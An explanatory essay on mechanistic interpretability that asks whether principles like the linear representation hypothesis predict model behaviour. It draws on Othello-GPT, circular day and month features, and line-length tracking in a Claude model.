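# Whether general principles found inside neural networks can predict what models will do

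## What reverse engineering a network means, and what counts as a prediction

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. They often call this reverse engineering, because they start from a finished system whose inner workings nobody wrote by hand and try to recover the procedure it runs. Some also hope to find general principles that hold across networks. If many networks share the same internal organisation, researchers could use such principles to learn something about a network that nobody has examined yet, or even one that nobody has trained yet. Whether these principles have produced predictions is a narrower question than whether interpretability is useful, and answering it requires defining some terms.

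### Networks, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes those changes and repeats the process an enormous number of times. This method is called gradient descent. Engineers choose the examples, the measure of error and the layout of the arithmetic, but not the procedure that the weights end up carrying out. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers therefore have to study the trained network to find out what procedure it uses.

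The network does its arithmetic in layers. An activation is the list of numbers (a vector) that the network computes at a given layer while processing an input. Activations change with the input, while weights stay fixed after training.

Most of the language models that interpretability researchers study are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one vector for each. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream, and each layer both reads from it and adds to it:

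stream after a layer = stream before it + what the attention heads add + what the feed-forward block adds

An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. For each position it computes a query, a key and a value. When the current position's query matches an earlier position's key, the head copies the earlier position's value, after some reshaping, into the current position's stream. The feed-forward block transforms the information already at each position separately.

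Because components only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus the sum of the earlier components' outputs. (Barez and colleagues leave out a rescaling step here, most of which can be folded into the neighbouring arithmetic.) A researcher can therefore separate one head's contribution from the total.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and stores, such as "this text is in French". In language models, you often can't find a feature by looking at a single neuron, which is one number in the activation, because the same neuron can respond to things with no visible connection. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrates this with a neuron that is active both for Barack Obama and for list variables in Python code (*Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, interview with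 The Inside View, 2023).

The leading alternative is the linear representation hypothesis: networks store features as directions in activation space and combine them by adding. As a formula,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where h is the activation, each d is a fixed direction that stays the same for every input, and each a is the strength of that feature on this particular input.

Take a toy network whose activations have only two numbers. Let the direction for "in French" be (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for "about cooking" be (−0.6, 0.8). These are at right angles and each has length 1. A French recipe might have strength 2 for French and 1 for cooking, so the activation is

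2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2).

Neither number in (1, 2) means "French" by itself. To recover the French strength, multiply the activation entry by entry with the French direction and add up: 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2. The same sum with the cooking direction gives 1. (In two dimensions there is room for only two directions at right angles; real networks seem to pack in many more features by letting directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.)

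In the interview, Nanda argues that we should expect networks to represent features as directions because networks consist mostly of linear algebra. A neuron can do little with an incoming vector except take a weighted sum of its entries, so the next layer needs only one step to pick up a feature that lies along a direction. This makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't prove it. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, that this is true of only some concepts. They cite counterexamples to the strong version and regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

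### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually find something like the French direction in a real network by using a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from the activations. They run a few thousand labelled texts through the network, record the activations, train the probe on some of them and check its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, like the sum that gave 2 above.

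A probe's high accuracy shows that the information can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it. One worry is that the probe computes the answer itself. Nanda's example is a very dumb language model with GPT-3 as the probe: GPT-3 could surely pick out the adjectives, but we would learn nothing about the dumb model. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the same concern about complex probes, which is the main reason for preferring linear ones. Another safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and measure how much its accuracy drops.

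Using a simple probe does not address the other worry, that the network may not use the information the probe reads. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used about 70,000 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the right answer. Probes still identified tense from these networks' sentence vectors with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 80 to 83% for networks trained on the same amount of ordinary, mixed-tense text, so it depended very little on whether tense was useful for the training task.

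Much of the tense information came from the networks' pre-trained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, this time with ordinary training text, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%. The exact numbers may not carry over, because the networks were older designs than transformers and the probe had a hidden layer. But a network can clearly contain information left over from the word vectors it started with.

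To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change an activation or remove a component while the network runs, and see how the output changes. In the toy network, erasing "French" means subtracting the French part, 2 × (0.8, 0.6), from (1, 2), which leaves only the "cooking" part, (−0.6, 0.8). If the network had been continuing the recipe in French and now switches to English, the French direction affected the output. A gentler variant, activation patching, replaces part of the activation instead of erasing it. The researcher records the French part of the activation on a French text, substitutes it into the run on an English text, and checks whether the output shifts towards French.

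Probes and interventions sometimes give different results. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers removed information such as part of speech from a model's activations, and found that high probe accuracy did not always go with a large effect on performance. If removing information has no effect, the network may still use that information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Removal can also damage neighbouring features, so a drop in performance may come from that damage instead.

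With enough interventions, a researcher can try to map a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The components may be features, or attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and the connections carry information between them.

### Four things to predict

One demanding standard for understanding a network is being able to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, from knowledge of its mechanism. But "predict" can mean several things, and evidence of success at one kind of prediction is often weak evidence of success at the next.

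The most modest prediction is about what researchers will find inside another network. It relies on universality, the claim that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. The standard example is induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Neel Nanda" has appeared earlier in a text, they raise the probability of "Nanda" after the next "Neel". Researchers found them in a simplified two-layer transformer, and Nanda reports that they occur in basically every model he and others have looked at, up to 70 billion parameters. He also bets that learned algorithms in general are fairly universal, but adds that nobody had checked this very hard.

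A principle may also predict the effect of an intervention, that is, how the output will change if a researcher alters the activations in a specified way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied a network trained on the board game Othello. They found directions in its activations that represent whose piece is on a square, and report that they could use these to control the network's behaviour with simple vector arithmetic.

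It is harder still to predict how a model will handle out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that did not occur in training. Suppose someone types a string of randomly chosen words and then starts the same string again. A model that has only memorized common phrases should fail to continue the string, but a model with working induction heads should continue it correctly, because their procedure doesn't depend on which words are involved. Such strings are a useful test because these two accounts of the model lead to the same predictions for ordinary text but different ones for repeated random words. Nanda says that models handle these strings perfectly well, though they lie far outside the training text.

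The most ambitious predictions are about models that do not exist yet. Suppose a company plans to fine-tune an assistant (train it further on a smaller, specific dataset) on conversations with a very agreeable customer service team. It might want to know beforehand whether the new model will also flatter people who ask it for medical advice. Because the fine-tuned network does not exist yet and can't be examined, the forecast has to come from the training data, the starting model and whatever principles connect them to the outcome.

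These targets get harder in roughly that order, because each gives the forecaster less to observe. There may be exceptions, since predicting the side effects of an intervention in a very large model may well be harder than predicting how a tiny model handles unfamiliar inputs. The later targets are also more valuable for safety. Knowing that a familiar circuit will appear in a larger model mostly saves researchers time. A reliable forecast for unfamiliar inputs would cover situations that no tester thought to try, and a forecast about an untrained model would come while its developers could still change the plan.

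### Before the test and after it

One researcher might write down in advance that subtracting the French direction will make the model continue French recipes in English at least nine times in ten. Another might subtract it first and then interpret the output. If the output is English, she concludes that the direction encodes French; if it is Spanish, that the direction separates French from related languages; and if it is gibberish, that the direction has to do with fluency. Any of these conclusions might be true and could be a good start for the next experiment. But no output could have proved her wrong, so we can't use her success to judge how far to trust her about the next direction.

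Much ordinary work on circuits is closer to the second researcher's than it may appear. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers commonly define a capability by a dataset of queries, search for a small set of components, and count the circuit as a success if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. Most sets of components would fail this test, but it covers only the kind of input that guided the search. A forecast about other inputs needs a separate test.

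Timing alone isn't enough either. A prediction has to rule something out, and an explanation that any outcome would satisfy predicts nothing even if its author publishes it years ahead. The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis comes close to this. "Some concepts are directions" survives almost any experiment, whereas "this concept, in this network, is a direction" can fail by Friday. A starker case in the survey is a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues about matching a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm. If the researcher allows a complicated enough translation between the two, the match succeeds for an arbitrary network, including one whose weights are still random. Such a match can't be evidence that a trained network runs the algorithm. Restrictions on the translation, for example that it be linear, are what give the claim content. (There are also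 attempts to count in numbers how much surprise an explanation removes.)

When researchers claim a success, it matters what they had committed to beforehand, how much they adjusted afterwards, and which results would have counted against their claim. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that interpretability mostly explains after the fact and has shown little predictive capacity. By contrast, Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* presents the Othello network as a demonstration of the linear hypothesis's "real predictive power".

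The hope is that knowing general principles would make future models less confusing. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* includes "better prediction of future systems" among the reasons for doing the work. Researchers who already knew how networks tend to store concepts and build circuits could approach a new model with definite expectations, and would notice sooner when it didn't fit them. Nanda says in the interview that someone with no idea what is going on will find it hard to notice what is surprising.

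## Othello-GPT: a board position stored as directions

Nanda expected networks to store features as directions, but a result from late 2022 seemed to contradict him. Researchers built Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it tracked the position on the board, apparently in a nonlinear form. The dispute over that form is a useful test of the linear representation hypothesis because people took sides before anyone knew the answer.

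### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change discs far from the one just placed, and the same disc may change colour many times in a game.

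Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. It was not given the rules, a picture of the board or any information about which squares are neighbours. It had eight layers with eight attention heads each, and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. One version learned from a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games that a computer generated by picking legal moves at random. Most later work uses the random-move version, and the results below come from it unless I note otherwise.

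Li and colleagues then checked how often the network's top-ranked move was illegal. The rate was 0.01% for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on championship games, and 93.29% for a network with untrained weights. Memorized games can't explain the low rates. The researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest. Its top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never encountered.

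### Linear probes failed and non-linear probes worked

A network might predict legal moves from many shallow regularities, or it might first compute the board position. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations.

Linear probes did poorly, getting 20.4% of squares wrong even at the best layer. They got about 27% wrong on a network with random weights, so training had made the board only slightly easier to decode linearly. Non-linear probes, which had one hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer. On the random network they still got about 26% wrong, which suggests that they weren't simply computing the whole board themselves. The researchers concluded that the trained network represented the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

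Li and colleagues also edited the network's activations. Suppose square E6 holds a white disc and they want the network to continue as if the disc were black. They use gradient descent to adjust the activation, not the weights, until the non-linear probe classifies E6 as black. They repeat the edit at several layers in a row because later layers can partly undo a single edit.

If the edited board has ten legal moves, the network's ten highest-ranked moves should be exactly those ten. The researchers counted each illegal move in that list and each legal move missing from it as an error. Over 1,000 edits they found an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For another 1,000 edits, which produced positions that legal play can never reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. So the network used the board information that the probe read from its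 activations, even for boards unlike any in its training data.

### From "black" to "mine"

Nanda found these interventions impressive, but he distrusted such powerful methods. He thought that researchers who understood how the network stored the board should be able to read and change it with much simpler tools. He leaned towards the view that the network stored some simpler features linearly and the non-linear probe computed the colours from them, though he counted the successful interventions as moderate evidence against this. He would have been notably more pessimistic about reverse engineering neural networks if the representation had turned out to be truly non-linear.

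He wasn't alone in expecting a linear answer. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had made the same prediction in advance, in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original experiment. Wattenberg expected the representation to be genuinely non-linear. (Nanda learned of this exchange only afterwards, and his account of it is secondhand.)

Neither prediction specified which features the network would store. Nanda found them by looking at individual neurons. When he patched single neurons' activations between two move lists that differed only in the last move, one neuron in layer 5 restored about 75% of the difference in a particular move's score. He then collected the positions that activated this neuron most. D1 was white and E2 black in some of them and the reverse in others, but D1 always belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about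 to move.

This suggested to him why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, so black discs are the mover's own discs on one turn and the opponent's on the next. He trained a linear probe only on positions where black was about to move, and its accuracy was close to perfect. It also worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped the black and white labels.

### Why no weighted sum gives the colour

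A small calculation shows how a network can contain all the information about colour while a linear probe fails to find it. Take a square with a disc on it. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour b, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product of the two:

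| About to move | Owner of the disc | t | m | b = m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | Opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player to move | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the network stores m and t along two directions. A linear probe can compute only a score of the form

score = u × m + v × t + c

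with fixed numbers u, v and c, and it classifies the disc as black when the score is positive. For the two black discs in the table, this requires u + v + c > 0 and −u − v + c > 0. Adding these gives 2c > 0. For the two white discs it requires −u + v + c < 0 and u − v + c < 0, which add up to 2c < 0. No number c satisfies both, so no choice of weights works.

A probe with a hidden layer has no such difficulty, because

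b = |m + t| − 1.

When m and t are equal, the absolute value is 2 and the result is +1. When they differ, it is 0 and the result is −1. Two hidden neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, so a non-linear probe could recover the colour even if the network never stored it directly. Nanda speculates that the original probes did this. His one-sided probe worked because black was always about to move, so t was always +1 and b was equal to m.

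This explanation also roughly predicts how often linear probes fail. The number of empty squares falls from 60 to none over a full game, so on average about 30 of the 64 squares, or 47%, are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would be right about 47 + 26.5 = 73.5% of the time. Li and colleagues' best linear probe was right 79.6% of the time, and the best linear probe for colour in Nanda and colleagues' later paper was right 75.0% of the time. Linear probes seem to have found the empty squares but learned little about colour.

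### Testing the new labels

Nanda's first interventions were a handful of case studies, which he called the weakest part of his investigation. He had to adjust the size of the edits by hand, and some worked only at a different layer. In the later paper, Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg tested the idea more systematically. They trained linear probes on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and measured the probes' accuracy on 1,000 held-out games.

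| Method | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of the square at that point in the game | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The simpler probe did slightly better than the complicated one after nothing but a change of labels. To check that the network uses the new directions, Nanda and colleagues repeated the interventions with them. Where the original method had needed many steps of gradient descent, theirs was a single addition to the residual stream at each layer they edited:

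new activation = old activation + α × d

Here d is the probe's direction for, say, "this square is mine", and α sets the size of the edit. To change an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own, they pushed the activation along the "mine" direction for that square. This left an average of 0.10 errors over 1,000 test cases, compared with 0.12 for the non-linear method and 2.72 without an edit.

They also tried removing a disc by pushing along the "empty" direction, an edit Li and colleagues had not tested. The average error fell from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the non-linear method. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes and also reports near-perfect edits using their directions.

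### Whether the hypothesis predicted this

Nanda's claim of "real predictive power" has some merit. Olah made the prediction before the answer was known, an informed colleague disagreed with it, and the evidence at the time was against it.

A determined researcher can nearly always redescribe a concept until it becomes linear. In any non-linear probe that works, each hidden neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and so picks out a direction. The researcher could name whatever those directions measure and claim that the network stores these newly named features linearly. If "mine" and "theirs" had failed, Nanda could have tried other labels, and no particular failure would have forced him to give up the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this problem by imagining a network that calculates gravity and contains a neuron holding the square of the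 distance between two objects. One could call that a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that which feature is "natural" may depend on the observer.

The redescription here was modest, though. The same two labels worked for the whole board, and they came from the rules of the game, with no numbers to tune. Turning every disc over and switching the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, so a network that classifies discs as the mover's or the opponent's can use the same machinery for both sides. Nanda also mentions that Haoxing Du observed the same thing about the two players' stones when analysing networks that play Go. The result would be far less convincing if each square had needed its own set of labels.

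The interventions answer the objection better, because relabelling the board changes what the probe learns but not how the network responds to an edit. If the "mine" directions had merely correlated with something the network used, adding them should often have produced the wrong moves. The researchers could also use a fixed direction for each square and owner, without searching for a new edit in each game. This supports the linear account, which the low error rate alone couldn't establish because the non-linear edits had worked about as well. The researchers still had to choose α and the layers, so the edits involved some fitting too.

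Evidence also comes from parts of the network that the board edits didn't touch. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to alternate earlier moves, some to the current player's and others to the opponent's. One would expect this from a network that sorts discs by owner.

The researchers also made a more precise prediction about empty squares. A square outside the centre is empty exactly when nobody has played there, so the "empty" direction for A4 should point roughly opposite to the vector that the first layer's attention heads add to the residual stream after a move at A4. The researchers could calculate that vector from the network's weights alone. They compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average across the 60 playable squares was −0.862, a striking match,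 since two random directions in 512 dimensions would usually have a cosine similarity within 0.1 of zero. This result is hard to dismiss as redescription, though it tests only the "empty" half of the account, which there was little reason to doubt.

The hypothesis was of some use before the discovery because it gave a reason to look for simpler features underneath the non-linear result. But Nanda found the right features by studying a neuron, not by following the hypothesis. Most of the convincing tests came after that, once the vague expectation had become a claim about particular directions for "mine" and "theirs". Nanda himself describes the results as "moderate evidence" that models learn linear representations in practice, a more modest claim than his phrase about predictive power.

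### What the directions did not reveal

A researcher who knows that the network stores the board as directions can infer little about what else it stores. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for whether a disc had just changed colour, which they describe as unexpected. A linear probe detected these flips with an F1 score of up to 97% (F1 combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct). The network also used this feature. When they subtracted the direction for a disc that had just flipped, the average error on the resulting board was 0.49, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

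From about halfway through the game, the network's top-ranked moves were often all legal at an earlier layer than the one at which the probes first had all 64 squares right, and this became more common as the game went on. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a network that works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves should complete the board first. The result held when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares needed to make the moves legal.

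A plausible explanation is that most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network can use a shortcut. Yet editing the network's stored board still worked on positions from the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The researchers therefore suspect that the network has more than one circuit for the same job, which an account based only on the board would leave out.

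The directions also don't explain how the network works out who owns each disc. Researchers who examined the neurons in 2024 tentatively concluded that it combines many local rules. For example, one neuron becomes active when a player has just moved at A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", since the player who just moved is now the opponent. The rule can be wrong because it doesn't check who owned the discs in between, and later layers have to correct its errors. It also applies only to those squares. The researchers found no general rule for trapped lines that the network could apply anywhere on the board, though they couldn't rule one out.

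They found a similar arrangement for choosing moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns in which an empty square sits next to a line of opposing discs with the player's own disc at the end. In the later middle layers, neurons that each specialised in a single move covered about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly.

The network's method may still be orderly. A person or an ordinary program would update the board after each move, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't feed its finished board for move 20 back into its early layers for move 21, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. A tidy program rewritten to run all its checks at once might also look like many local rules. If a short recipe could generate all the rules, it would be fair to call that recipe an algorithm, but nobody has shown that one exists for Othello-GPT.

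The difference matters for forecasting behaviour because a general rule for trapped lines should work on any board, while a collection of local rules may have gaps for arrangements that were too rare in training. Such gaps might explain the 0.01% of predictions that are illegal, but the 2024 researchers offered this only as something to investigate. Either way, we can't use the linear hypothesis to predict which positions will cause errors, because it describes how the network stores its conclusions, not how it reaches them.

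### Other networks and other tasks

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) looked for an internal board in a wider range of networks than Othello-GPT. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. When trained on the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. They then looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's on the same games. They report that the models' representations matched closely, even when the method for finding the map had no paired examples to learn from, and they regard this as considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes.

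That seems too strong. They compared activations from the last hidden layer, just before the prediction. Models that rank the same moves as legal should have somewhat similar activations there, whether or not they used an internal board to find those moves. The comparison supports universality, but it is less direct evidence about the board than an edit that changes one square of a model's internal board and produces the right new moves.

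Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two consecutive moves. On the full random-game data, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This rise is puzzling if the models simply work out legal moves from an accurate board, because the second move should be only slightly harder than the first. The researchers take this to mean that tests of a single next move miss much of what playing the game involves.

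Successful edits show that Othello-GPT uses its board to predict legal moves, the task it was trained for, but none of these experiments shows whether it would use the board for a new task. Suppose it were fine-tuned to predict which player has more discs. If it used its existing board, it should learn this from few examples and handle unfamiliar positions well, but it might instead rely on some simpler clue in the move list. Yuan and Søgaard tested adaptation in the opposite direction, from language to Othello, and found that earlier training on language often made the models worse at the game. The probes' accuracy falls near the end of games, which is one reason for caution about new tasks, since the network may track the board only as closely as predicting legal moves requires.

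Nanda describes work on Othello-GPT as a bet that transformers share some underlying principles, and that studying a network small enough to take apart can reveal them. He thought the bet was plausible because Othello-GPT is a real transformer trained to predict the next token, and its task is hard enough that researchers can't guess the solution in advance. He also expected the bet to be wrong in some ways, and didn't think Othello-GPT's particular circuits would turn up in GPT-3. He has since changed his mind about parts of this research programme.

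The differences Nanda lists between Othello-GPT and language models are large. Othello has 60 possible moves and a clear distinction between legal and illegal ones, and the current position captures everything relevant about the game so far. Othello-GPT probably also has more capacity than it needs. Nanda estimates that it can devote about 128 of its 512 dimensions to the board, two for each square, whereas a language model has far more to keep track of and may rely on methods that need less capacity. The concepts in Othello are also unusually simple. A square can only be empty, mine or theirs, and a couple of directions can easily represent those three states, while researchers have since found concepts in language models that form circles and curves.

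## Circles and curves: where one direction per concept was too simple

Many concepts in ordinary text are more complex than the state of an Othello square. In 2024 researchers reported that several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which preserves their order and keeps Sunday next to Monday. Giving each day a separate, unrelated direction would lose the order, and a single direction running from Monday to Sunday would put those two days at opposite ends. Whether this finding counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on which version is meant, because researchers had been using the name for several different claims.

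### What counts as linear

The hypothesis has a weak version, which covers some features, and a strong version, which covers all of them. Separately, researchers disagree about whether a feature may have more than one direction.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, point out that the name had historically covered two claims. One is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line. The other is that a model's state is a sum of such representations, with only a few active at a time. They reject the claim about lines and keep the claim about sums, which gives

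h ≈ V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Each f is now a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and each V is a fixed set of directions that maps the list into activation space. For a day of the week, the list might hold the two coordinates of a point on a circle. If every list has one entry, the formula is the same as the old one.

In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal results that the company asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting, Chris Olah argued that such features are still linear. He calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and a more intense feature has a longer vector, regardless of the number of dimensions. The circles that Engels and colleagues found seem to fit this definition, because the radius varies with intensity and the whole shape looks more like a cone. Engels and colleagues first titled their paper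 *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) and changed the title after the discussion that followed.

Even when a concept has only one direction, "linear" can mean different things. Victor Veitch says in his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that he soon stopped trying to decide whether the linear representation hypothesis was true and started trying to understand what it meant. He counts at least three meanings in the literature. One is that pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", all differ in the same direction. Another is that a linear probe can read the concept, and a third is that adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves others alone. His formal account, written with Kiho Park and Yo Joong Choe, starts from the word pairs.

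The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for changing it. Park, Choe and Veitch show that the two coincide if one measures angles so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are at right angles. Their account covers only concepts with two values, so it doesn't apply to the days of the week.

### Days around a circle

A circle in two dimensions doesn't prove that the model needs a two-dimensional feature. A position on a map takes two numbers, but we can treat it as two separate features, latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that either vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or are never active together, like dog breeds that each have their own direction. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

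To see why a circle resists splitting, put Monday at angle 0 and each later day a seventh of a turn further on:

x = cos(2πk/7), y = sin(2πk/7), with k = 0 for Monday, 1 for Tuesday and so on.

Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). If x is 0.62, y can take only two of its seven possible values, so x and y aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. They are also usually both nonzero, rather than one at a time. Real activations are noisier, and the researchers replaced the strict conditions with two scores for how close a feature comes to being splittable.

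The researchers searched for multi-dimensional features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions and plotted the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Other groups showed the months and the years of the twentieth century in the same way. When the researchers ranked 1,000 groups by their scores, the days came 9th, and the months and years were both in the top 28. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable multi-dimensional features.

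The researchers intervened on two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right; Llama got 29 and 143. The researchers trained a probe to find the plane in which the days form a circle. They then moved the activation from one day's place on the circle to another's, for example from Monday's to Thursday's, and set everything outside that plane to its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle, it should now favour Saturday. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt.

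The researchers also moved Mistral's activation to places inside and outside the circle, where no day normally lies, and found that the angle determined which day the model treated it as. Phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" produced activations slightly nearer to Monday, which there would be no reason to expect if the days were seven unrelated directions.

However, finding a circle in a model is a poor guide to what the model can do. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions, about as many as it would get by guessing.

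Finding a circle of months in a model also doesn't show how the model calculates with them. Earlier work found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month four months after June by treating June as 6 and adding 4, rather than by moving four places round the circle. It uses features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as it does for ordinary addition. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding.

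Todd and colleagues then trained the model to bring these features closer to perfect circles, without correcting its answers. Accuracy on month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, so the geometry was a good training target. But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy to just 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size did no better. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain. Training had evidently changed something useful that their description of the geometry left out, so a forecast based on that description would have been wrong about the edit.

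### Order stored as size

Circular features still fit the other half of the hypothesis, which says that features combine by adding and that a longer vector means a stronger feature. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a case where length means something else. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a list of tokens. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries everything it has read in a single vector. To repeat the list, the network has to remember both the tokens and their order.

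The smallest networks distinguished positions by the size of each token's vector. In a simplified version, the network adds the first token's vector at full strength, the second's at a tenth and the third's at a hundredth. Every position uses the same directions, so no position has its own subspace for a linear probe to find. To read the second token, one has to identify the first and subtract its vector. Csordás and colleagues confirmed this by learning the scale for each position and using those scales to read and change individual tokens. Larger networks trained on the same task had linear representations.

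This refutes the claim that neural networks always store features linearly. It is weaker evidence about language models, because they are transformers, which keep a separate vector for every token and so have less need to compress a whole list into one vector. Still, the difference between small and large networks suggests that the form of a representation can depend on how much room a network has, so findings from networks of one size may not hold at another.

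### How a Claude model tracks the length of a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often have line breaks at a fixed width, and a model trained on them has to predict where the breaks fall. A person can see the end of the line coming. A language model receives only tokens, which don't come with character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, manages it. (A manifold, in this setting, is a smooth curve or surface.)

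Researchers removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width. In their main example, the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model should start a new line.

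The researchers began with probes and patching but made little progress. They later realised that they had often trained their simple linear probes to predict quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They made more progress with a dictionary of features similar to a sparse autoencoder's. It contained ten features that each responded to a range of positions in the line, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65.

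These overlapping ranges suggested a curve. The researchers averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve similar to a helix. A linear probe also explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, which shows how easily a curve can look like a straight line in a probing experiment.

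A curve lets the model represent 150 counts as vectors of similar length that are still far enough apart to distinguish, without giving each count its own direction, which would use up 150 dimensions. If the counts lay along one straight line, the model would have to spread them over an enormous range or pack neighbouring counts so closely that noise would blur them. A network can also rotate a curve, and the model uses this ability.

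To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers erased the six-dimensional subspace in an early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, and hardly changed elsewhere. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

Changing c changed whether the model broke the line.

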